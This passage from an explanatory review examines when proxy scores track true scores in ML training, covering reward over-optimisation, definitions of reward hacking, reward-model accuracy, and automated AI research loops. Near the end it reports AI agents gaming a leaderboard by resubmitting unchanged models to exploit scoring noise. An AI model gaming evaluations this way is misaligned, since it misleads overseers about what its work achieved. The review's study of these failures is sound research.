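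rate of change of average y = covariance of x and y

rate of change of average x = variance of x

The true score rises if it is positively correlated with the proxy score among the current answers, and falls if the correlation is negative. Dividing the true score's rate of change by the proxy score's rate of change gives the slope of the true score against the proxy score at that moment in the run.

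This explains how a fixed proxy can start as a good guide to the true score and become a poor one. Training changes the answers, and the correlation between proxy and true scores can be lower among the new answers than among the old ones, or negative. Real training only approximates the idealised step because all prompts share the same network, so an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

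The comparison has to be among answers to the same prompt. GRPO, the algorithm that Ye and Benton used, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and only the advantages affect training. This is run-mean centring with prompts in place of runs. Suppose 80% of the variance of both scores lies between prompts, because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose also that the prompts' average proxy and true scores correlate perfectly, but the proxy can't tell good answers from bad ones within a prompt. By the identity for pooled correlations, the correlation over all answers is then .80, even though the proxy gives training no useful information.

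Ye and Benton therefore correlate the proxy's and the expert's advantages for each prompt, then average the correlations across prompts. For the story-writing model, they used 50 prompts with 16 answers each. They made several kinds of proxy by giving the weak model different grading instructions, and compared the correlation at the start of training with what happened during training.

Among proxies that graded by a written rubric, a higher initial correlation usually led to a higher expert score at the best point of the run. The initial correlation predicted this score less well across different kinds of proxy. Some proxies that graded from a few worked examples also had high correlations, but over-optimisation set in sooner with them. After 350 training steps, the team updated the grading instructions using the expert's ratings of new answers. This only partly repaired the proxies, and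 the correlation generally stayed below its value at step 0.

Fine-tuning the weak model on the expert's complete written assessments gave a more robust proxy than fine-tuning it on the expert's scores alone. With the scores-only proxy, the correlation dropped quickly during training and the expert's score began to fall earlier. We would expect this order of events from the idealised step. But some rubric proxies with reasonable correlations also led to over-optimisation soon after an update, so a positive correlation at one step doesn't guarantee that the expert's score will keep rising for the next hundred.

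*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) uses a correlation of this kind to define reward hacking. The proxy must correlate positively with the true score over the situations and actions produced by a reference policy, such as the policy before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy leads to a policy with a lower true score than the reference policy.

Their definition of reward hacking is stricter than the definition of over-optimisation. On the illustrative curve above, over-optimisation begins at the peak, d = 10.3, but reward hacking begins only at d = 28, where the policy becomes worse than it was before training.

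The reference correlation also gives a guarantee, which weakens as the policy moves away. Measure both scores in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy score is then r times the true score plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true score and has a standard deviation of √(1−r²). Optimisation can raise the average error by at most √(1−r²)·√χ². Here χ² (the chi-squared divergence) is the average, over the reference policy's answers, of the squared relative change in their probabilities. It follows that

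gain in true score ≥ (gain in proxy score − √(1−r²)·√χ²) / r

With r = .8, the square root of 1 − r² is .6. A policy that gains .4 on the proxy with √χ² = .5 must have gained at least .125 on the true score. If it moves twice as far, to √χ² = 1, and gains .5 on the proxy, the lower bound on its true gain is −.125, so the true score may have fallen. Reward hacking can therefore occur even when the proxy and true scores have a correlation of .8 before training. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the χ² divergence during training instead of the KL divergence, which RLHF usually penalises.

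### Whether a more accurate proxy trains a better policy

Most comparisons across runs test whether a better reward model leads to a better policy. The usual measure of a reward model is its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set for which it picks the better answer.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same language model by flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each of the ten took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, the team recorded the proxy's accuracy and the gold score that a policy gained by optimising the proxy, as a fraction of what it gained by optimising the gold model directly. (The paper treats this fraction as a measure of "regret", although a higher value is better.)

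The correlation between accuracy and this outcome was .75 when the policy was optimised by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it was .64. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they carry less information than 90 separate experiments would.

One reason for the difference may be that best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is only 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Reaching a divergence of 27, where the first of Wang and colleagues' methods peaked, would take more than a trillion answers per prompt. Wen and colleagues also describe best-of-n as more local and stable, and therefore more predictable.

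With PPO, testing the reward model on the same kind of prompt as the policy did not reliably make its accuracy a better predictor of the policy's results. The reward model's accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of only .15 with the policy's results on maths prompts, while its accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of .31 with those same results. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on maths prompts had the higher correlation, as one would expect (.61, compared with .28 for safety prompts).

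Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each unit of proxy gain would then bring, on average, a fixed fraction λ of a unit of gold gain, where λ is the gold score's share of the proxy's variance. They solved the relation between λ and accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives it directly:

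accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√λ)/π

Wang and colleagues ran their experiment with three proxies, and the formula gives a λ for each:

| Accuracy against the gold model | Implied λ | Gold scores in the actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | .46 | Strongest over-optimisation |
| 85.7% | .81 | Peaked, then flattened or fell with several methods |
| 95.2% | .98 | Similar for most methods |

If the proxy's errors were independent noise, lower accuracy would slow the gold score's rise but never make it fall. The gold score did fall with the 85.7% proxy, so that proxy's errors were not independent noise. As training went on, the policy must have produced more of the answers that the proxy overrates. A test on a fixed set of answers can't detect this change. Wen and colleagues found that proxies with similar accuracy led to widely different amounts of over-optimisation.

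In some experiments, a less accurate proxy even led to better results. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported an "accuracy paradox" on question-answering tasks, in which language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with highly accurate ones.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar reversal between "Thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, and "Answer-Only" judges, which give only the verdict. The Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak gold score. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which means the gold judge would pick the Answer-Only policy's story about two times in three.

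This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies, because the two types of judge also learned by different methods, each setting has a single run per judge, and the gold judge is itself an Answer-Only model. A comparison within one type avoids some of these problems. A Thinking judge had an accuracy of 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

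*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) explains that accuracy might not be enough, partly because it does not measure how widely the scores are spread. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the policy's answers nearly the same score. In the idealised training step above, the average proxy score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, so this perfectly accurate model would train the policy very slowly. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores could improve the policy more in the same time. The spread also depends on the policy's answers, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work poorly for another.

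The second reason is that some errors help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which answers become more likely under policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case they analyse, each answer has a separate adjustable weight, and a higher weight makes the answer more likely. Its weight changes at a rate equal to

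probability of the answer × (its score − the current average score)

An answer that the policy already writes often therefore gains weight quickly, even if its score is mediocre. Here is a made-up example with three possible answers, in which the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0:

| Answer | Probability | True score | Rate when training on the true score | Proxy score | Rate when training on the proxy |
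|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | .60 | .5 | +.114 | 0 | −.006 |
| Best | .01 | 1 | +.007 | 1 | +.010 |
| Bad | .39 | 0 | −.121 | 0 | −.004 |

If the policy trains on the true score, the mediocre answer gains weight about 16 times as fast as the best one, and the policy can stay stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If it trains on the proxy, only the best answer gains weight. The average true score then falls slightly at first, because the policy moves away from the mediocre answer before it often writes the best one. The proxy and true scores therefore move in opposite directions early in the run, even though the policy is moving toward the best answer. A team that stopped at the first drop in the true score would miss the later rise.

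Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can speed up learning when the mediocre answer starts out more likely than the best one. A wrong score does almost no harm if the policy hardly ever writes the answer. The same is usually true if the wrong score is below the policy's initial average, unless the answer is one of the best. Harmful errors include the familiar case of a high score for a bad answer, and a middling score for a bad answer, which only slows learning.

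The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients, but the team also tested the idea on real language models. It designed versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it is expected to do. These usually correlated better with the policy's final performance than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Ranking runs with one shared proxy

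The comparisons above relate the accuracy of each run's own proxy to the run's final result. This helps a team decide which reward model to train on, but it doesn't measure the between-run correlation of proxy and true scores. A team that has trained ten policies on one reward model and wants to release the policy with the highest score needs to know whether the gold model would rank the ten in the same order.

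Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that the correlation between runs depends on when the runs stop. If the runs share a starting policy and a proxy and differ only in how far they have moved from that policy, the proxy score mostly measures that distance. On the illustrative curve, three runs that stop at d = 6, 8 and 10 have gold gains of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.1, so the run with the highest proxy score is also the best. If they stop at d = 12, 16 and 20 instead, the gains are 3.1, 2.7 and 2.0, and the run with the highest proxy score is the worst.

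Seeds could also differ in how much they exploit the proxy's errors, which would give them different values of β in the formula. At d = 15, a run with β = .25 has a gold gain of 4.8, and one with β = .3 has a gold gain of 2.8. The two runs have the same proxy score if that score depends only on distance.

Wang and colleagues collected the data needed for a direct test: five seeds per method, one proxy for most of the methods, and both scores throughout each run. However, they report averages and spreads over the seeds, not whether the seeds with higher proxy scores also had higher gold scores. They also list a proxy score for each of the nine methods at its gold peak, and across methods these correlate with the peak gold scores at about −.33. This correlation is not safe to use because the listed proxy scores may all be readings from a single curve at nine KL divergences. The scores follow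 the order of the KL divergences exactly, and the main plot has only one proxy curve, taken from the team's own method.

Wen and colleagues must also have most of the necessary data. They used each of their ten reward models in turn as the gold model, so each has scored the policies trained on the others. For each pair of models, they could treat one as the proxy and the other as gold, then correlate the two models' scores over the same policies. The paper reports only the correlations with accuracy.

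The robot experiments by Luo and colleagues are still the closest to a direct test, because Robometer scored the policies from all five rewards on one scale. However, five data points are too few to give a clear answer.

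## Collections of trained models compared with one another

Researchers often compare dozens of trained models, and sometimes thousands. They compute the proxy after training and check whether it correlates with the true score, such as accuracy on new data. Usually the models were not trained to raise the proxy.

Most of these collections contain one finished model per run. Each group is a set of runs that share a property, such as the number of layers, so a correlation within a group is still a correlation between runs. A Simpson's paradox in such a collection therefore doesn't show how the scores change during a run. Researchers need saved checkpoints to see that, and fewer studies have them.

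### A reversal among networks grouped by depth

Entrants in a 2020 contest had to devise a measure that predicts how accurately a trained image classifier will label new images. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a Simpson's paradox among the classifiers that the organisers had released. Task 1 had 96 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and Task 2 had 54 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

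Each point in their analysis is a finished network, and each group contains networks with the same number of layers. The groups therefore correspond to architectures rather than single runs. Networks within a group differ mainly in batch size (how many images are used in each training step), dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero). The true score is accuracy on test images.

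Both proxies are computed from the network's weights, without any data. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. *LogSpectralNorm*, which measures the scale of the weights, is the base-10 logarithm of a layer's largest eigenvalue, averaged over the layers. *Alpha* measures the shape of the eigenvalue distribution. In well-trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues λ falls off roughly as λ to the power −α, so a smaller α means a longer tail. *Alpha* is the average of α over the layers.

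Statistical learning theory, which derives upper limits on a model's error, suggests that networks with a lower LogSpectralNorm should be better. Martin and Mahoney's rival theory suggests the same for a lower Alpha. In earlier work, they had combined the two metrics in *AlphaHat*, which multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the products.

The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each metric and test accuracy in Task 2. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

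| Task 2 group | LogSpectralNorm | Alpha | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | .36 | −.25 | −.14 |
| 10 layers, first group | .60 | −.67 | −.38 |
| 10 layers, second group | .47 | −.87 | −.87 |
| 13 layers | .01 | −.74 | −.75 |
| Trend over all networks | Negative | Positive | No reversal |

A pooled slope always lies between the within-group and between-group slopes, so the group averages of both LogSpectralNorm and Alpha must trend in the opposite direction to the networks within the groups. A team that had settled on ten layers and was choosing a dropout rate could reasonably prefer the network with the lower Alpha, but it would tend to choose badly if it also used Alpha to choose the number of layers.

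LogSpectralNorm behaves as learning theory predicts in the pooled data but not within the groups, so the pooled plot alone would seem to support the theory.

The evidence for Alpha's reversal is stronger than for LogSpectralNorm's, since LogSpectralNorm shows no trend in the 13-layer group. But some of Alpha's fits are also weak, and its strongest correlation, −.87, comes from a group whose listed settings allow only six networks. Two of the four groups have the same depth, so the trend across depths is based on only three values. Martin and Mahoney plot the pooled trends but tabulate coefficients only for the separate groups and their averages. Neither metric reversed in Task 1.

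AlphaHat removes the reversal in Task 2 but does poorly in Task 1. In five of the six Task 1 groups its τ lies between −.06 and .10, and in the sixth it is .70, the opposite sign to Task 2. This is probably because AlphaHat multiplies a number that falls with accuracy by one that rises with it. In Task 2, Alpha has the stronger relation to accuracy (an average R² of .58 against .19), so the product follows Alpha. In Task 1 the two are about equally strong (.55 and .50) and can cancel each other out. AlphaHat would therefore be little help in choosing training settings for a Task 1 network. Martin and Mahoney also introduced Alpha as a quality metric in this paper, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

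Even training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly in Task 1. In four of the six groups, the networks that fitted their training images better did worse on test images.

### Comparing models that differ in one setting

Before the contest, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues had proposed a way to stop differences such as depth from driving the correlation, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimisation algorithm) and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Each data point is one trained network. The outcome is the *generalisation gap*, the error rate on new images minus the error rate on training images, so a good proxy should be high when the gap is large.

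The team stopped every network at about the same training loss. Otherwise, a proxy could have predicted the gap just by reflecting how far training had gone.

To compute their controlled coefficient, you pick one setting, such as depth, and hold the other six fixed, which leaves a group of three networks that differ only in depth. You compute τ within that group, repeat this for all 729 combinations of the other six settings, and average the results. You then do the same for each of the other settings and average the seven figures. Like run-mean centring, this removes everything that the members of a group have in common.

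The difference from an ordinary correlation can be large. Jiang and colleagues calculated how a hypothetical measure would score if it reflected a network's depth perfectly and were otherwise random. The table compares it with three real measures. *Path norm* is computed from the products of weights along every path through the network. *Inverse margin* is high when the network scores correct answers only slightly above the alternatives. *Sharpness* is high when small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

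| Measure | τ over all networks | Controlled coefficient | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and nothing else | .362 | .11 | | |
| Path norm | .373 | .311 | .934 | .270 |
| Inverse margin | .124 | .121 | .758 | −.593 |
| Sharpness | .484 | .516 | .824 | .148 |

By the ordinary correlation, path norm is hardly better than a measure that contains no information except depth. The controlled coefficient clearly separates them.

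Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that the controlled coefficient can hide failures because it is an average. For example, inverse margin has a positive average but usually gives the wrong answer when only dropout changes.

Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst case instead. They grouped networks into what they call environments, each a pair of configurations that differ in one setting, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each configuration, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap. Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every pair in at least one environment. One measure based on sharpness did well at predicting the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed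 completely from four to five.

They also found that many comparisons were too noisy to use. Varying a network's width changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 width environments remained after they discarded those dominated by chance. Jiang and colleagues did not filter theirs this way, so some of their low coefficients for width may reflect noise in the gap.

Judging a measure by its worst case is a strict standard, because adding environments can never improve the worst case. It suits a theory meant to explain generalisation everywhere. A team making only one kind of decision would learn more from the results for that decision. For instance, most of the 24 measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the training set size.

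### Checkpoints that leave the line of finished models

Two positive correlations can still lead to different predictions. Image classifiers that do well on the standard ImageNet test also do well on ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The proxy score here is accuracy on ImageNet, called *in-distribution* accuracy because the test images resemble the training images. The true score is accuracy on ImageNetV2, called *out-of-distribution* accuracy.

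Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a line to a large set of finished models, with one model as one point. With logit(a) = ln(a/(1−a)), the line is

logit(accuracy on ImageNetV2) = .9225 × logit(accuracy on ImageNet) − .4896

The fit is very close, with an R² of .996. The line predicts about 63% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, and about 47% for one with 60%.

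The team then fine-tuned models on ImageNet that had been pretrained on a larger image dataset, testing a checkpoint after each pass through the training data. Here each point is a checkpoint, and each group is a fine-tuning run. Midway through fine-tuning, the checkpoints rose above the line of finished models, meaning they did better on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. By the end, they had returned to the line. Both accuracies kept rising as this advantage disappeared, so the within-run correlation stayed positive.

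Suppose a checkpoint scores 60% on ImageNet and 51% on ImageNetV2, 4 points above the line through finished models, and the run ends on the line at 75% and 63%. The model gains 12 points on ImageNetV2 after that checkpoint, but the line predicts a gain of 16. Using the line to compare the checkpoint with a finished model of the same ImageNet accuracy would also underrate the checkpoint.

Models that started from random weights didn't leave the line in this way, so the path of a run depends on its starting model. The path also depends on the choice of true score. The fine-tuned model that ended on the line for ImageNetV2 stayed above it on two other test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

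Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the lead but couldn't. One possible explanation for losing it was that fine-tuning makes a model forget what it learned earlier. A network they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39% on ImageNet, its earlier task. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet score at 63%, but the network still lost its lead on new images.

The fine-tuning method seems to matter less. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods and found that six gave similar out-of-distribution robustness. The seventh, linear probing, trains only a final layer and did worst.

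### Better pretraining scores and worse fine-tuned models

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it. Its scores at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, are therefore only a proxy for its scores after fine-tuning.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) separately fine-tuned many checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-1B, a small language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Each data point is a checkpoint, with its benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. Because all the checkpoints come from the same run, the result is a within-run correlation in the strict sense.

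Before fine-tuning, the scores rose throughout training. After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions and answers, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens of text did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion, so the correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was positive up to about that point and negative beyond it. Over-optimisation shows the same pattern, although no model here was trained on a reward model.

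The effect is small, and benchmark scores also vary by chance from one checkpoint to the next. The team did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving scores on that task but lowered some general benchmark scores. Whether the proxy failed depends on which of these is the true score.

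The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is also a confound. It falls steadily during pretraining, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch, with a separate run for each length of pretraining, and brought the learning rate down to zero in every run. Each data point is a whole run, so this is between-run evidence.

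In one study, researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of trained language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the noise did. At first, the improvement from further training outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the improvement.

A simplified network shows how this can happen. It learns a set of features one after another, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If the weights then receive noise with variance γ², the new feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs. The net change is

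2dγ²σ − σ²

If 2dγ² is .5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the disturbed network's loss by 3, and learning one of strength 1 lowers it by .5. Learning a feature of strength .4 raises that loss by .04, although learning any feature still improves the undisturbed network.

Fine-tuning the small models produced a pattern similar to the one seen with random noise. Even with the learning rate that gave the best result on each fine-tuning task, longer pretraining eventually led to worse results on the task itself for two of six datasets, and to worse prediction of ordinary text for four of the six.

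Later work disputes how much of this comes from the amount of text. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to the falling learning rate, which makes small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Different final learning rates can't explain the effect in the small models, because every run ended at zero. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't rule out the schedule as a cause.

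Validation loss can also be a misleading guide for choosing between runs with different learning-rate schedules. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models that differed in their schedule, including some with a billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lowering the learning rate gave a better validation loss at the end of pretraining, but models with little or no lowering were often as good or better after fine-tuning.

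The fine-tuning method also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from general text to instructions. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated Springer and colleagues' comparison with a gradual switch, and also with some pretraining text mixed in throughout. Both changes reduced the harm from long pretraining, so a pretraining score can be a better proxy for a team that makes either change.

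### Predicting which pretrained model will fine-tune best

Comparing many pretrained models of the same size tests more directly whether pretraining scores can be used to choose between runs. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) pretrained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter language model, varying the training objective, the mixture of texts and how the texts were filtered and labelled. Each data point is one variant at the end of pretraining, and all 50 are treated as a single group. The team fine-tuned each variant on three kinds of task and checked, for all 1,225 pairs, whether a pretraining score correctly predicted which variant would perform better after fine-tuning.

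The usual score is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A second version measures how well the model fills in missing stretches of text. The third score in the table measures how well the model answers questions using supplied documents, with only five worked examples and no fine-tuning.

| Share of pairs with the better model picked | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with supplied documents | Questions from memory |
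|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Fill-in perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Five worked examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly on each of the three tasks. If there are no ties, its shares of correctly ranked pairs correspond to a Kendall's τ of −.34, −.24 and −.29, so models that predicted the next word better tended to be worse after fine-tuning. A classifier that combined five pretraining scores did somewhat better than any single score on two of the three tasks, but ranked about a quarter of pairs wrongly. Mistakes were more common when the two models had similar results.

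Part of the negative correlation may come from differences in training objective. Some variants were trained to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next word, which puts them at a disadvantage on ordinary perplexity. If gap-filling also prepares a model well for fine-tuning, the correlation across all variants would be negative even if perplexity predicted fine-tuned performance well among models with the same objective.

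Models of different sizes show the opposite relation, since larger models have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning. The correlation between perplexity and later performance therefore has opposite signs between size groups and within this one. The two results come from different collections of models, so they aren't a Simpson's paradox in a single data set. Still, a team that trusts perplexity because it predicts performance across sizes could easily pick the wrong variant at a fixed size.

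### What a collection of models can't show

Jiang and colleagues set every combination of their settings, so depth was not tied to dropout or any other setting. Public collections are neither balanced in this way nor randomized. A developer with a larger budget may train a larger model on more and cleaner data, and spend longer tuning it. An analyst can group the models by size or depth, but not by differences that the developers never recorded.

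Published models are also a selected sample, since developers are more likely to release a model that has scored well. This selection can considerably weaken the correlation. Suppose the proxy and true scores are normally distributed with a correlation of .8 among all trained models. If developers publish only the tenth with the highest proxy scores, the correlation among the published models is about .48. If a high score on either measure is enough for release, the correlation can become negative, as with the two coin tosses. Developers also rarely publish checkpoints from the middle of training, which is why the evidence on OLMo-1B comes from one run. We can't estimate from one run how much the within-run correlation varies.

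Finally, a collection can't show what would happen if someone trained a model to improve the proxy. Nobody had trained the contest networks to lower Alpha, for example, so its correlation with accuracy might not hold after such training. Jiang and colleagues considered testing measures by adding each one to the training objective, but explained that the result would be hard to interpret. The extra term might make the network harder to train. If adding it made no difference, that might be because ordinary training already keeps the measure low.

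## Automated research and search runs scored on held-out tests

In an automated research run, an AI agent built on a language model tries to raise a proxy score by writing and running code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The run produces a series of finished candidates, which researchers can then score on other tests. Unlike public collections of models, such runs can supply many candidates from one optimisation process and, if someone funds repeat runs, many processes with the same goal.

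### The loop and its best-so-far curve

An agent proposes a method, such as a recipe for training a model or a program that solves a scientific problem. An evaluator runs the method and returns a score. The agent reads the score, usually with a record of earlier attempts, and proposes another method. When the time or money runs out, the team keeps the method with the highest score. The evaluator's score is the proxy, and the true score comes from a held-out test that the agent never sees or from a broader assessment of the method.

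Papers on such runs usually plot the highest proxy score so far against the number of candidates. Here is a made-up run with five candidates:

| Candidate | Proxy score | Best proxy score so far | True score | True score of the current leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 11 |

The best-so-far proxy score climbs from 10 to 19, while the leader's true score rises to 13 and then drops to 11. The third candidate has the highest true score but never leads. Across the five candidates, the correlation between proxy and true scores is about .01. The best-so-far curve depends only on the proxy scores, so it gives no information about the true ones. It can't fall, and it would tend to rise even if all the candidates were equally good, because the maximum of several noisy scores tends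 to grow as more are added.

To find out whether the proxy score predicts the true score, a team has to measure both for candidates from throughout the run, including those that never ranked first.

### Anthropic's search for ways to correct unwanted behaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a loop of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. Agents running on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that correct unwanted behaviour in smaller language models. The study covers ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests).

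For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote down its method before seeing any result, and another model checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the score to a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Because the agents built on one another's results, their work counts as one run, not five. The main experiment has one run for each kind of behaviour, each with 44 to 221 candidates.

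The proxy combines three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The proxy score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of .9, .9 and .1 have an ordinary average of .63 but a geometric mean of .43, so a method must improve every benchmark to score well. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting score, the method gets zero. The evaluator also disqualifies methods that significantly lower the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The best proxy scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

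The team had two further measures, a held-out benchmark that the agents were never told about and an audit with Petri. Petri is a tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations and rates its behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the searches found methods that work. But the comparison is between one candidate and the starting point, while within-run correlation depends on differences among the candidates. If nearly every method helped to some degree, a team could pick one at random and still beat the untrained model.

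Some agents tried to exploit noise in the proxy by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of the resubmissions reached the top three of its leaderboard. Resubmitting can raise the best-so-far curve even when the model hasn't changed.

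### Audits at four points of the ranking

For deception and prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing), Chen and colleagues audited more than the winning method. They ranked every method that had a positive proxy score and had passed the capability check. They then ran 100 three-turn audits on each of four methods: the lowest-ranked, one a tenth of the way up the ranking, one from the middle and the winner.

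| Model | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. For prompt injection, the middle method was 6.2 points safer than the untrained model, and the winner was 6.6 points safer. For deception, the winner did slightly worse than the middle method, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the winner could be somewhat better.

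If a safer audit counts as a higher true score, the rank correlation between proxy and true scores over the four methods is .8 for deception and 1 for prompt injection. These figures are a poor reason to rely on the leaderboard for the final choice, because a team that has to keep one method chooses among the leading ones, and among those the audits show little or no benefit from a higher proxy score. The main text's summary, that the audit score improves as the benchmark scores rise, describes the ranking as a whole and not the top half.

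The lowest-scoring deception method had a positive proxy score, indicating an improvement over the untrained model, but its audit score was significantly worse than the untrained model's.

Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations for the flat upper half, but have not run the experiments that would distinguish them. The first is that the benchmarks have a ceiling, and once a method satisfies them, further gains may not correspond to anything the audit measures. The second is that the small models have a limit, and the leading methods may already produce the safest behaviour that a model of this size can learn in half an hour of training without losing other abilities.

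The third reading is that nothing flattens at all, because the audit improves by the same amount each time the proxy score doubles. Suppose the bottom method closed 1% of the gap, the middle one 50% and the winner 82%. Going from 1% to 50% takes 5.6 doublings, but going from 50% to 82% takes only .7 of one. The deception audit improved by 2.7 points from the bottom to the middle, so this reading would predict a further gain of about .3. The measured change was .2 points in the wrong direction, with a combined margin of error of about .9, and is compatible with that prediction. (The 1% and 50% are invented for the calculation.)

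If the benchmarks have a ceiling, the agents need more varied benchmarks. If the models have a limit, the same proxy might again separate good methods from very good ones on a larger model or with longer training. If the returns follow the logarithm, the proxy still works at the top, but 100 audits per method are too few to detect it. Auditing several methods from the upper half of each ranking would help test this last possibility, because only two of four methods spread over the whole range fall in that half.

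### Optimising one benchmark instead of several

The team also tested what happens with a narrower proxy. One group of agents worked on prompt injection and received its score from a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The team then scored the same method on three others:

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
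| Tensor-Trust Extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor-Trust Hijack | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (the held-out benchmark) | 69.4% |

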